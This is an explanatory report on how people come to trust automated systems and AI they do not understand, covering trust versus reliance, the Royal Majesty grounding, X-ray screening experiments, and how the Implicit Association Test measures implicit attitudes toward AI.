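# Why people trust automated systems without understanding them: implicit attitudes and the calibration of trust

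## What do trust, reliance and implicit attitude mean here?

Trust in automation is a subject in psychology and in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment. Researchers study people's attitude toward machines that do part of their work or thinking for them, how that attitude forms, and whether it leads people to use the machines well. Early research concentrated on the military, aviation, banking and manufacturing, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), and has since spread to offices, online services and artificial intelligence. Few users in any of these settings could describe how their system works, but they still have to decide, often many times a day, whether to rely on it.

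*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Autopilots and chatbots both fit this definition. Li and colleagues call AI a sophisticated form of automation, but they use "automation" on its own for older systems that follow fixed rules. In this report, the word covers both AI and those older systems.

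Airport security screening is a convenient example because many of the experiments on trust used this task. A screener looks at an X-ray image of each bag and decides whether to send the bag on or stop it for a search. An automated aid examines the same image and marks anything that might be a threat. Airports already use such aids for explosives, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* describes newer algorithms for guns and knives that airports were beginning to test. The screener doesn't know how the aid tells a knife from a hairbrush. She knows only what it marks and sometimes, after a search, whether it was right.

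### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The screener's goal is to stop weapons without holding up the queue. She is uncertain because she cannot open every bag, and vulnerable because she will answer for a knife that gets through. A passenger who watches the screen out of curiosity may think the aid is clever, but this is not trust, because the passenger does not depend on the aid.

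Some other researchers have used "trust" to mean an expectation about what another party will do. Roger Mayer and colleagues defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to that party, which is the most common definition in research on organisations. A few writers meant the risky position a person is in after acting. Lee and See organise these definitions using a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. The screener believes that the aid found most of the test weapons during training. That belief, and how she feels about it, lead to the attitude that the aid will help her. She then intends to search whatever it marks and pass whatever it leaves unmarked. When a bag arrives, her behaviour may or may not follow that intention.

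Here, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour that may follow from it. If trust meant following the aid, every screener who followed it would trust it by definition, and we couldn't ask whether they followed it because they trusted it. Li and colleagues report that automation researchers now widely treat trust as an attitude, while researchers who study trust between people more often describe it as willingness.

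Whether someone relies on a system depends on more than how much they trust it. If the screener has to press a key to see the aid's verdict, she may trust the aid and intend to consult it but not have time because the queue is backing up, or she may decide that the verdict isn't worth the effort. Lee and See give both as reasons why people fail to use automation they trust. A heavy workload can also increase reliance. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that competing tasks can draw attention away from monitoring a system even when trust in it is low. A screener who is also answering a colleague's question may let the aid's verdict stand without thinking well of the aid. Self-confidence matters too, at least in principle. If two screeners trust the aid equally, the one with more confidence in her own judgement has less reason to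 defer to it.

In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) had 253 undergraduates search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, with an automatic screener they could use or ignore. The thesis separates the decision to use the aid from the decision to check it for errors once it is in use. Trust in the aid and liking for it had significant effects on both decisions. Self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability at the task, had no significant effect on either, alone or in combination with trust. This is one null result from students with no career at stake, and Lee and See cite earlier experiments in which self-confidence did matter, so it would be rash to conclude that it has no effect.

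*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that correlated trust with reliance, which it calls dependence, and finds that the correlation across people was quite low on average. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists trust, the system's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience with the system as contributors to dependence on automation that is always present. An experiment that records only how often people follow an aid therefore does not measure their trust, and a questionnaire about trust only weakly predicts how much they will rely on the aid.

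### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the older vocabulary for reliance that goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can show itself as a failure to monitor the system or as a biased decision. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause of it. The newer terms over-reliance and under-reliance apply most easily to single pieces of advice:

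| | The aid is right | The aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The screener follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The screener rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

When the aid marks nothing, that also counts as advice that the bag is clear. A screener who passes a bag with a knife in it because the aid marked nothing is over-relying on the aid, as is one who stops a harmless bag because of a false alarm.

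A count of over-reliance does not by itself show that anyone trusted too much. If an aid judges 95 of every 100 bags correctly and a screener would judge 85 correctly on her own, then by always following the aid she over-relies five times in 100 but still does better than she would alone. She could improve on that only if she could tell which bags the aid had got wrong. To show that she trusted too much, a researcher has to compare her trust with the system's real ability. The match between the two is called calibration. A similar argument arises in research on complacency, the poor monitoring of automated systems. Some researchers infer complacency only when an operator has missed an error, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular. Others compare how often the operator checks with how often it would be best to check.

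Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the cable to the GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from speed and heading without allowing for wind or current. It signalled the change with one second of chirps and two abbreviations on a display about three inches high. It could also have triggered a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot could not detect the change and went on steering by the inaccurate positions for more than 30 hours (Lee and See give 24).

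The officers had other evidence of their position. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) recounts that the bridge had a second, radio-based position receiver, which the officers regarded as a backup. On the last evening the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several red ones, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He had also told the ship's master that he had seen a marker buoy when he had not. He testified that he did this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island and 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

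The investigators put the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge system first in their statement of probable cause. They also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the system and the procedures for operating it, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Parasuraman and Riley have a further category, abuse, for cases in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and they note that abuse can promote misuse. A navigation system that signals the loss of its satellites with a one-second chirp could plausibly be an example of abuse. Nobody measured how much the officers trusted the GPS. The second officer's testimony comes close to a statement of trust, but otherwise the officers' attitude has to be inferred from their behaviour, much of which workload, habit or poor training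 could also have produced.

Under-reliance seldom leads to an accident inquiry, so it is less well documented. Lee and See take their example from Shoshana Zuboff's field studies of workplaces adopting computers, published in 1988. Some paper mill operators rejected the automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Zuboff also found more trust and acceptance among operators with previous exposure to computer systems, which suggests that unfamiliarity played some part in the rejection, whatever the quality of the controllers. The rejection counts as under-reliance only if the controllers would have done the job better, which we have to assume. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and doesn't need that assumption. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people an X-ray screening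 task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They found high disuse of both advisors, so people who reject an automated aid's advice need not be reluctant about machines in particular.

### General readiness to trust, stated and implicit

A screener on her first day with the aid has no experience of it, but she is not neutral towards it, partly because of her propensity to trust machines. Merritt and colleagues describe this propensity as a stable, trait-like tendency to trust or not trust machines. Their questionnaire measures it with six statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." That statement is about machines in general rather than this particular aid. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* makes the same distinction, with 12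 items about the specific system that participants had read about and six about machines in general.

Lee and See expect such general tendencies to matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as a person gains experience with the particular system. They also warn against confusing a trusting disposition with gullibility. In a 1993 experiment, Indramani Singh and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a related questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

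A questionnaire can capture only what people are able and willing to say about themselves. An implicit attitude is an evaluation that comes to mind automatically, and researchers infer it from behaviour such as response speed. The usual instrument is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. The screener might agree on a questionnaire that she usually trusts machines, yet be slower in the IAT to pair machines with good words than with bad ones. These results would not contradict each other, because the questionnaire records a considered judgement while the IAT is meant to measure a first reaction.

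"Implicit" therefore describes how researchers measure the attitude and how it becomes active. It does not mean "unconscious", although many people read it that way and some of the founding texts encouraged them to. Corneille and Hütter (2020), in *Implicit?*, quote a 1995 definition by the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, which refers to traces of past experience that people fail to identify, or identify wrongly, through introspection. By 2017 Greenwald and Banaji were using the word to mean only that the measure is indirect, and they said explicitly that indirect does not mean unconscious. Corneille and Hütter find that researchers use "implicit" for indirect measurement, for automatic responses and for a supposed store of mental associations, often without noticing the switch, and they recommend giving the word up. This report keeps it because the research on machines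 uses it, but their criticism applies here too. The report uses the word for both indirect measurement and automatic activation, and a fast sorting task does not by itself prove that a response was automatic.

Whether people are aware of their implicit attitudes is in dispute. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 studies in which participants predicted their results on five IATs about social groups before taking them. The predictions matched the pattern of each person's scores fairly well, with a corrected average correlation of .56. But participants may have guessed from knowing which prejudices are common in their society. Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, repeated the test with baked goods, where tastes are less widely shared, and the predictions were about as accurate. *Awareness of Experimentally Created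 Implicit Attitudes* reports evidence against awareness. In four studies with 4,448 participants, the experimenters created new attitudes and pushed the implicit and stated ones in opposite directions, so that anyone who guessed from their stated opinion would guess wrong. Predictions then either bore no relation to the implicit attitudes or were accurate only for people whose implicit and stated attitudes happened to agree. The experimenters concluded that earlier participants had probably inferred their scores rather than found them by introspection. None of these studies asked about machines. Machines are a familiar category, like social groups and baked goods, but familiarity also gives people more to guess from, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people are aware of their implicit attitudes toward machines.

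People can be aware of an attitude without knowing how it affects their trust. A screener might know that she has a warm first reaction to machines and not realise that it has raised her trust in this aid. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of implicit attitudes on trust in an automated system in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, and concluded that users may not be able to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do. Nobody is better placed than the screener to say how far she trusts the aid, but she may be wrong if she says she trusts it because of the knife it found on Tuesday.

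## How can trust form without understanding?

The screener trusts the aid to some degree from her first day, without knowing how it works. Lee and See argue that trust matters most in this situation. Someone who fully understood a system and followed a fixed procedure could work out when to rely on it and would need little trust. But nobody has time to follow every step of a complex system's computation, and no procedure covers every bag. Research on organisations suggests that trust replaces supervision when managers cannot watch their staff, and that it serves as a rule of thumb for choosing under uncertainty. Lee and See apply both ideas to machines. If the screener trusts the aid, she doesn't have to inspect every unmarked bag as though she were working alone.

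This argument explains why people need trust, but it does not show that their trust is well founded. A rule of thumb saves effort by leaving things unchecked, so whether the screener's trust is well founded depends on the information behind it and how she uses that information.

### Reasoning, analogy and feeling

Lee and See describe an analytic, an analogical and an affective route from information to trust. On the analytic route, a person estimates how likely the system is to be right, weighs the gains and losses, and updates the estimate with experience. In Drzakowski's X-ray experiment, for example, participants won 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one, and they won 25 for clearing a harmless bag and lost 25 for searching one. Searching a bag therefore scored better on average whenever the chance of a weapon was above 20%. About 30% of the bags contained weapons,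 and the better of two versions of the aid was right 85% of the time. If that version was equally accurate on bags with and without weapons, a bag it marked had a 71% chance of containing one, and a bag it cleared had a 7% chance. Someone with no other evidence should have followed it. The worse version was right 65% of the time, so the chances were 44% and 19% on the same assumption. Following it was still just worthwhile, leaving aside the few seconds it took to run.

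This arithmetic requires only a record of the aid's results, not knowledge of how it works. Knowing how it works allows a further kind of analytic reasoning. If the screener knew that the aid recognised knives by their outline, she could predict that it would have trouble with a knife seen edge-on, even if she had never seen it miss one. Lee and See doubt that people do much reasoning of either kind, because studies show that expert decision makers seldom calculate consciously or compare all their options.

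The analogical route takes less effort. The screener places the aid in a category, such as certified airport equipment, and gives it the trust she gives to other members of that category. People trust engineers they have never met in much the same way, because they know engineers must meet standards of education and regulation. Reputation and gossip also work by this route. People tend to respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but Lee and See cite a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues in which a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this slowdown. The rumour contained no information about how the alarms worked. Trust of this kind can collapse when circumstances become abnormal or when the person has chosen the wrong category. People may class a system as a competent assistant because its wording is polite and professional, before it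 has shown any competence.

Lee and See give the affective route the most weight. They describe trust as ultimately an emotional response. Reasoning and analogy contribute to it, but feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. They quote a boiler operator whom Zuboff interviewed after computers had moved the work away from the furnace: "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." The operator was uneasy because familiar cues were gone, regardless of how good the new controls were.

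Lee and See cite card-gambling experiments by Antoine Bechara and colleagues as evidence that feelings can guide choices before reasoning does. Healthy players began to sweat slightly before risky choices, and to avoid them, before they could identify the choices as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex played much worse, although their reasoning was intact. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later asked players more detailed questions and found that they often knew more about the decks than Bechara's account allows. The experiments make it plausible that feelings affect how people rely on machines, but that claim needs evidence from people using machines.

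### Performance, process and purpose

Trust also differs in its basis, which Lee and See divide into performance, process and purpose, following a 1992 proposal by John Lee and Neville Moray. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that Mayer and colleagues identified as the grounds for trusting a person. A machine has no benevolence, but a user can trust its designers' intentions.

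Only process requires knowledge of the mechanism, and people who lack that knowledge can still make inferences about the process. A screener who sees the aid find several knives may conclude that its method must be sound. She may also infer performance from purpose, reasoning that the aid presumably finds knives because the airport bought it to do so. Either conclusion could be wrong. She may even feel that she understands the process after reading an explanation that gave her no information about it.

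In 1985, John Rempel and colleagues described trust between people as beginning with predictability, moving on to dependability and ending in faith. Bonnie Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order. When Muir and Moray tested this in 1996, they found the reverse, with faith important at the start and predictability later. Their operators had read what the automation was for before they saw it perform. Lee and See conclude that the order depends on which information arrives first. A new screener usually hears what the aid is for at a briefing, and can therefore trust it before it has examined any bags. But trust with only one basis tends to be volatile, and could be badly damaged if the aid misses a knife early on.

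*The Architecture of AI-Trust*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, distinguishes cognitive, emotional, moral, institutional and transitive bases of trust. Institutional trust depends on the organisations and rules behind a system. Transitive trust passes from one party to another, as when the screener trusts the aid because a supervisor she trusts also trusts it. She can have either kind of trust without knowing anything about the software.

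Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in Automation*, asked why trust varies. They reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers and sorted the influences into three layers. Dispositional trust is what this report calls propensity. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as the difficulty of the task, the workload and the person's mood. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system, first from its reputation and then from using it. A screener might trust machines readily, trust this aid less on a hectic morning, and trust it less still after three false alarms. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes trust as vague and unstable at first, shifting quickly with new information and then settling with experience. This fits Lee and See's expectation that disposition matters less as experience grows.

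### Where automatic evaluations come from

The associative-propositional evaluation model, which the psychologists Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen proposed in 2006, offers an explanation of how a feeling about an unfamiliar machine arises. Bossler, Noeltner and Kroenung summarise it for information systems researchers in *Formation and Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward IS* (2025). The model distinguishes two mental processes. In the associative process, which produces the implicit attitude, a person who repeatedly meets two things together comes to link them. Later, anything similar enough to one of them automatically brings the linked evaluation to mind. In the propositional process, which produces the stated attitude, the person treats that reaction as a claim about the world, checks it against their other beliefs, and accepts or rejects it.

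An association becomes active whether or not the person believes it. Bossler and colleagues give the example of someone who feels uneasy around a friendly dog because of a past encounter with an aggressive one. The unease conflicts with the belief that not all dogs are aggressive, and the person can settle the conflict by rejecting the thought that this dog is dangerous. But the rejection may not last, and the next dog can set off the same unease.

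Suppose the screener spent years with a scanner that kept breaking down. The new aid looks similar, and she feels a slight dislike for it. She reminds herself that a different company made it and that it did well in testing, so she says on a questionnaire that she trusts it. The dislike may still return the next morning. If the aid's marks then repeatedly lead to real finds, she could slowly form a more favourable association with it, but repeated searches of harmless bags could make the association worse. In this model, a person can immediately like or dislike a machine she has never used just because it resembles other machines.

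The model does not require separate stores of implicit and explicit attitudes in memory, or separate brain systems for the two processes. Applying it to an X-ray aid is an extrapolation from social psychology. Bossler and colleagues searched 21 leading journals and several major conferences in information systems and found only 12 papers that used implicit attitudes. In 2013, Merritt and colleagues tested whether automatic evaluations change trust in a particular aid.

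### Disposition, liking and mood in X-ray experiments

Much of the direct evidence on disposition and feeling comes from Drzakowski, who later published as Stephanie Merritt, and her colleagues. In her 2005 thesis, 253 students answered questions about their general readiness to trust machines before they learned about the aid. Their answers correlated modestly with their trust in the aid just before the task (r = .23), but after 20 minutes of screening the correlation was no longer significant. The questionnaire was not very reliable, but that would weaken both correlations, so it can't easily explain the drop. Drzakowski concluded that the students' preconceptions gave way to experience.

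Trust before the task also predicted trust after it less well among students who had to use the aid on every bag (r = .35) than among those who could choose (r = .52). One would expect this if experience replaces first impressions, but with about 125 students in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

In 2008 Merritt and Daniel Ilgen published *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*, in which 255 students did an X-ray task and answered the same six questions about trust at different times. The early answers reflected dispositional trust and the later ones reflected trust based on the history of use, and the two related differently to other variables. People also perceived the same aid differently depending on their personality, and their perceptions accounted for 52% of the variance in trust beyond what the aid's actual characteristics explained. Two screeners can therefore watch the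 same aid and form different impressions of it, so experience with a system does not necessarily give users an accurate sense of its reliability.

The evidence on liking is harder to interpret. In the thesis, students who liked the aid used it much more (r = .61), but Drzakowski measured liking only after the task, so using the aid may have led them to like it. She had tried to make half the students like the aid more by calling it "your automated assistant", but this made no significant difference. Liking and trust at the end of the task were also so closely related (r = .74) that their effects are hard to separate.

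Merritt (2011) came closer to a causal test in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*. Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with an automated aid. Happiness raised trust in the aid and liking for it throughout the task. Early on, only liking significantly predicted reliance on the aid; later, trust did instead. Participants' estimates of the aid's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. The clips contained no information about the aid, so this is good evidence that feelings can affect trust without any understanding.

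But the effect of mood may not be dependable. *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a later dissertation, describes an experiment that induced emotions but found no significant relationship between them and trust or reliance. Propensity to trust, however, strongly predicted initial trust. A driving study, *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023), supports Merritt's finding. Since the results conflict, mood may influence trust, but a general effect has not been established.

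In the X-ray experiment with two advisors, Merritt and colleagues found that, among participants who relied on advice at all, those who liked the automation more than the supposed human shifted their reliance towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust significantly predicted reliance. The researchers suggested only that reliance may work differently when there are two advisors. The result doesn't show that participants were by then relying on advisors according to their accuracy.

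### Does reliability outweigh disposition and feeling?

If experience corrects first impressions, a system's performance should predict trust better than the user's disposition does. Research on robots has found this pattern. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports the results of a 2021 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues, in which the robot's performance had an average correlation of .60 with trust, compared with .22 for individual characteristics such as propensity to trust.

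The results for AI are less straightforward. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, pooled 65 articles and found that reliability predicted trust, but so did some factors with no bearing on performance. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, covered 104 articles and 592 effect sizes. The table gives some of the average correlations with trust, corrected for measurement error:

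| Factor | Correlation with trust in AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | .70 | .61 to .79 |
| Attitude toward technology | .65 | .37 to .93 |
| Belief that important others think one should use AI | .57 | .49 to .65 |
| Human-likeness | .32 | .22 to .42 |
| Transparency | .26 | .21 to .31 |
| Propensity to trust | .25 | .09 to .41 |
| Performance of the AI | .24 | .18 to .30 |

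On these figures, performance predicts trust in AI no better than propensity does, and much less well than it predicts trust in robots. Part of the difference may arise because Yu's performance factor combines accuracy and reliability with ease of use and the expectation that the AI will be helpful. Its effect also varied widely between studies, from slightly negative to above .5. Perceived ability predicts trust better than performance does, which fits Merritt and Ilgen's finding that perceptions predict trust beyond a system's actual characteristics. But people often rate an AI's ability and their trust in it on the same questionnaire, which probably inflates the correlation between the two.

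Trust was more strongly related to what other people think of AI than to transparency. This is consistent with the analogical route, though people who already trust AI may also assume that others approve of it. People's ability to understand the AI's output had a high average correlation with trust (.51), but the studies differed so much that the confidence interval included zero. This does not mean that understanding makes no difference. The evidence on emotion is even weaker, because emotion's average correlation with trust (.34) was not significant and fell to .07 when Yu left out one study.

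These averages don't show how trust changes with experience. Yu tested whether the results depended on the type of AI, the measure of trust, the study design and the setting, but did not compare new users with experienced ones. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that trust in AI varies between systems, people and contexts, so one average may describe few real cases. In *Trust in AI Revisited*, a survey of 97 Swiss bank employees that repeated an earlier study, perceived performance did not significantly predict trust in AI, although it had in the earlier study. A sample that small would miss a correlation of .24 about one time in three, so the result isn't strong evidence that performance was irrelevant to these employees. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a dissertation that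 followed people over repeated tasks and sessions, identifies the AI's performance as a key factor in how trust develops. It also reports that people became more tolerant of errors, sometimes inappropriately, as they grew familiar with a system.

The most defensible answer is that a system's performance usually comes to outweigh people's own disposition when they can see how well the system is doing. Drzakowski's students could see this easily, because they won or lost points on each bag and nearly a third of the bags contained weapons. An airport screener gets much less feedback. She learns about a false alarm when a search turns up only a hairbrush, but if she and the aid both miss a knife, she will probably never know.

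## How is an implicit attitude toward machines measured?

Researchers usually measure implicit attitudes with the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published in 1998. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) counted more than 3,000 peer-reviewed articles on research with the test.

### Sorting in seven blocks

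*Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues, 2022) analysed the responses of 829 people to an IAT with the categories "AI" and "humans". Five pictures showed machines at work: a pizza delivery drone, a driverless car, a war drone, a voice assistant and an automated production line. Five more showed people doing the same jobs. The test also used five good words, such as "lovely" and "delight", and five bad ones, such as "nasty" and "pain". The pictures and words appeared one at a time, and participants sorted each by pressing the E key on the left or the I key on the right.

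The table puts these categories into the standard sequence of blocks that Greenwald and colleagues describe.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | AI | Humans |
| 2 | 20 | Bad | Good |
| 3 | 20 | AI or bad | Humans or good |
| 4 | 40 | AI or bad | Humans or good |
| 5 | 30 | Humans | AI |
| 6 | 20 | Humans or bad | AI or good |
| 7 | 40 | Humans or bad | AI or good |

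In the blocks with four categories, pictures alternate with words, so the participant keeps switching between two kinds of judgement. If she presses the wrong key, she usually has to correct herself before going on, and the timer keeps running until she does. People tend to show a slightly stronger association for whichever pairing comes first, so researchers usually start half the participants with AI and good words on the same key. Fietta and colleagues also varied the order. Their fifth block reversed the keys for the words rather than the pictures, but AI still ended up sharing a key with good words.

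Suppose the participant already links AI with bad things. In blocks 3 and 4 she can treat everything on the left key as one kind of thing. In blocks 6 and 7 each key stands for two things that don't belong together in her mind, so she hesitates and makes more mistakes. In *Measuring Implicit Attitude in Information Systems Research with the Implicit Association Test*, Serenko and Turel (2020) explain this by "chunking", which means that people store strongly associated items as a single unit that takes less effort to use. In *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018) mention older experiments based on similar reasoning, in which people responded faster to the word "nurse" after "doctor" than after "bread".

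People can also be slow for reasons unrelated to their attitude. Greenwald and colleagues warn that a category will look disliked if people are unfamiliar with it or find its pictures hard to sort. They recommend testing beforehand that people sort the pictures in about 600 to 800 milliseconds with fewer than 10% errors. Pictures of AI risk being hard to sort because a driverless car, for example, looks much like any other car. Fietta and colleagues chose machines that were easy to depict, which helps with sorting but excludes software with no visible form. Experiments with atypical examples of a category, such as nettles and poison ivy for "flowers", have produced different results from experiments with typical ones, so a score from pictures of drones and driverless cars may not apply to an X-ray aid.

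### From response times to a D score

The D score compares the participant's average speed under the two pairings:

D = (mean time when AI shares a key with good words − mean time when AI shares a key with bad words) ÷ standard deviation of all those times

If a participant averages 900 ms when AI shares a key with good words and 750 ms when it shares one with bad words, and the standard deviation is 400 ms, then D is 150/400, or 0.375. Fietta and colleagues treat scores above 0.2 as a preference for humans, below −0.2 as a preference for AI, and in between as neutral, so this participant counts as preferring humans.

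Dividing the gap between the two mean response times by the standard deviation puts fast and slow people on the same scale. Someone with means of 1,800 and 1,500 ms and a standard deviation of 800 ms has the same D as someone with a gap of 150 ms and a standard deviation of 400 ms. The standard deviation is calculated from both pairings together, so a larger gap also increases it, which keeps D between −2 and 2. If every response took exactly 900 ms under one pairing and 750 ms under the other, the standard deviation would be about 75 ms and D would be almost 2.

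The standard procedure is to do this calculation separately for the short blocks (3 and 6) and the long ones (4 and 7), then average the results. If the participant's short blocks gave 0.40, her final D would be about 0.39. Fietta and colleagues used only the long blocks, as the earliest IAT researchers did before they found that including the short ones improved the measure. Researchers also drop responses slower than ten seconds and exclude anyone who answers in under 300 ms on more than a tenth of trials, since that person is probably pressing keys without looking.

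The sign of D depends on which mean the researcher subtracts from which. A positive score favours humans in Fietta and colleagues' study, but favours the technology in Serenko and Turel's guide, which uses Instagram as its example. A reader who compares the two without checking the order of subtraction will misinterpret one of the scores.

Cut-offs vary as well. Project Implicit, a website where the public can take IATs, uses 0.15 for a weak bias, 0.35 for a moderate one and 0.65 for a strong one (Cummins and Hussey, 2025, *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*). By those cut-offs, 0.375 is a moderate bias and 0.18 is a weak one, but Fietta and colleagues would class 0.18 as neutral.

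### A comparison, not a verdict on machines

An IAT with two categories measures only the difference between a person's attitudes toward them. On a hypothetical scale from −10 to 10, someone who feels 6 about AI and 9 about humans has the same gap as someone who feels −3 about AI and 0 about humans, so the IAT can't distinguish the two people. Since most people presumably feel warmly about humans, even someone fond of machines could easily get a positive D.

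Serenko and Turel recommend a neutral comparison for measuring one attitude alone. They compared Instagram with Microsoft Excel rather than Twitter because the Excel users they interviewed found the program neither enjoyable nor unenjoyable. A human colleague is the right comparison if we want to know whether a screener prefers the aid to the colleague, but something more neutral would be better if we want to know whether she likes the aid.

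A test that uses good and bad words measures liking, but a screener can dislike an aid and still trust it to find knives. Researchers could use words about trust instead, but this is difficult. Greenwald and colleagues recommend replacing negations such as "distrust", which take longer to process, with words like "suspicion". They also warn that if one set of words is more pleasant than the other, people may simply sort them as good and bad. Words about trust and suspicion would almost certainly have this problem.

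A D of zero means that the participant was equally fast under both pairings, but she may still have a preference. Hart Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the true neutral point on the race IAT is about half a standard deviation above zero, so the usual scoring finds a preference for white people in too many participants. *Meta-Analytic Use of Balanced Identity Theory* defends zero with a test based on a theory of how associations fit together, in which people who identify with a group and think well of themselves should also think well of the group. The theory predicts that if a sample averages zero on one of these three associations, the other two will be uncorrelated. Across 36 studies with 9,808 people, the correlation disappeared at almost exactly zero. This supports the usual reading of zero, but a particular test's scores can still be skewed if its pictures of machines are harder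 to sort than its pictures of people.

Other tests avoid the comparison or shorten the task. Cummins and Hussey compared six tests of attitudes about race, politics and the self by estimating the share of people whose score differed detectably from neutral. The table shows how much lower that share was for each of the other five tests than for the IAT.

| Test | What the participant does | Share with a detectable preference, compared with the IAT |
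|---|---|---|
| Brief IAT | Sorts under simpler instructions in a shorter IAT | 12 percentage points lower |
| Single-target IAT | Sorts good words, bad words and one category, such as AI | 30 points lower |
| Affect misattribution procedure | Sees a picture, then judges whether an unfamiliar symbol is pleasant | 49 points lower |
| Go/no-go association task | Presses a key only for items that belong to the named categories | 57 points lower |
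| Evaluative priming | Sees a picture, then sorts a word as good or bad | 58 points lower |

The single-target IAT suits the question of whether people dislike AI, because it doesn't include humans. *Blind spots of psychotherapists*, a 2026 study of stigma about mental illness, used a version with one category, citing doubts about the reliability of the go/no-go task. The disadvantage of the single-target test is that fewer individual scores differ clearly from neutral. This may be partly because contrasting a liked category with a disliked one produces a larger effect than either category alone, and not only because the single-target test is less precise.

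### How repeatable is one person's score?

Critics object that people's scores change too much between sittings. Greenwald and colleagues report an average correlation of .50 between two sittings, across 58 studies. Average consistency within one sitting is much higher, at .80. So only about half of the variation in single scores reflects something stable about the test-takers.

Greenwald and colleagues reply that a correlation of .50 is good enough for comparing groups or for correlating scores with other measures, and that repeating the Implicit Association Test (IAT) improves reliability. When researchers averaged eight tests that each person had taken over two years, the reliability rose to .89, as the standard formula for averaging predicts. Doctors take several blood pressure readings for the same reason. But Greenwald and colleagues agree with the critics that one IAT cannot accurately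 diagnose one person's attitude.

The standard error of measurement estimates the uncertainty in one person's score. It is the standard deviation of people's scores multiplied by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between sittings. If scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 0.40 and r is .50, the standard error is 0.28 and the 95% margin is ±0.55. The participant with a D of 0.375 could then have a stable score anywhere between −0.18 and 0.93, from a weak preference for AI to a strong preference for humans.

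Cummins and Hussey got narrower ranges by resampling each person's responses from a single sitting, which leaves out changes between sittings. Even so, a score of 0.35 on the race IAT had a range of 0.02 to 0.68, and a score of zero had a range of −0.38 to 0.38. They welcome the change Project Implicit has since made to the feedback it gives.

*Are we capturing individual differences*, a 2025 study of social-cognition tasks, gives one reason a test can work well for groups but badly for individuals. Psychologists tend to keep tasks that have a similar effect on nearly everyone, so people's scores on those tasks differ little. If nearly everyone sorts faster when humans share a key with good words, a test of attitudes toward AI could show a large average preference for humans and still rank individuals poorly.

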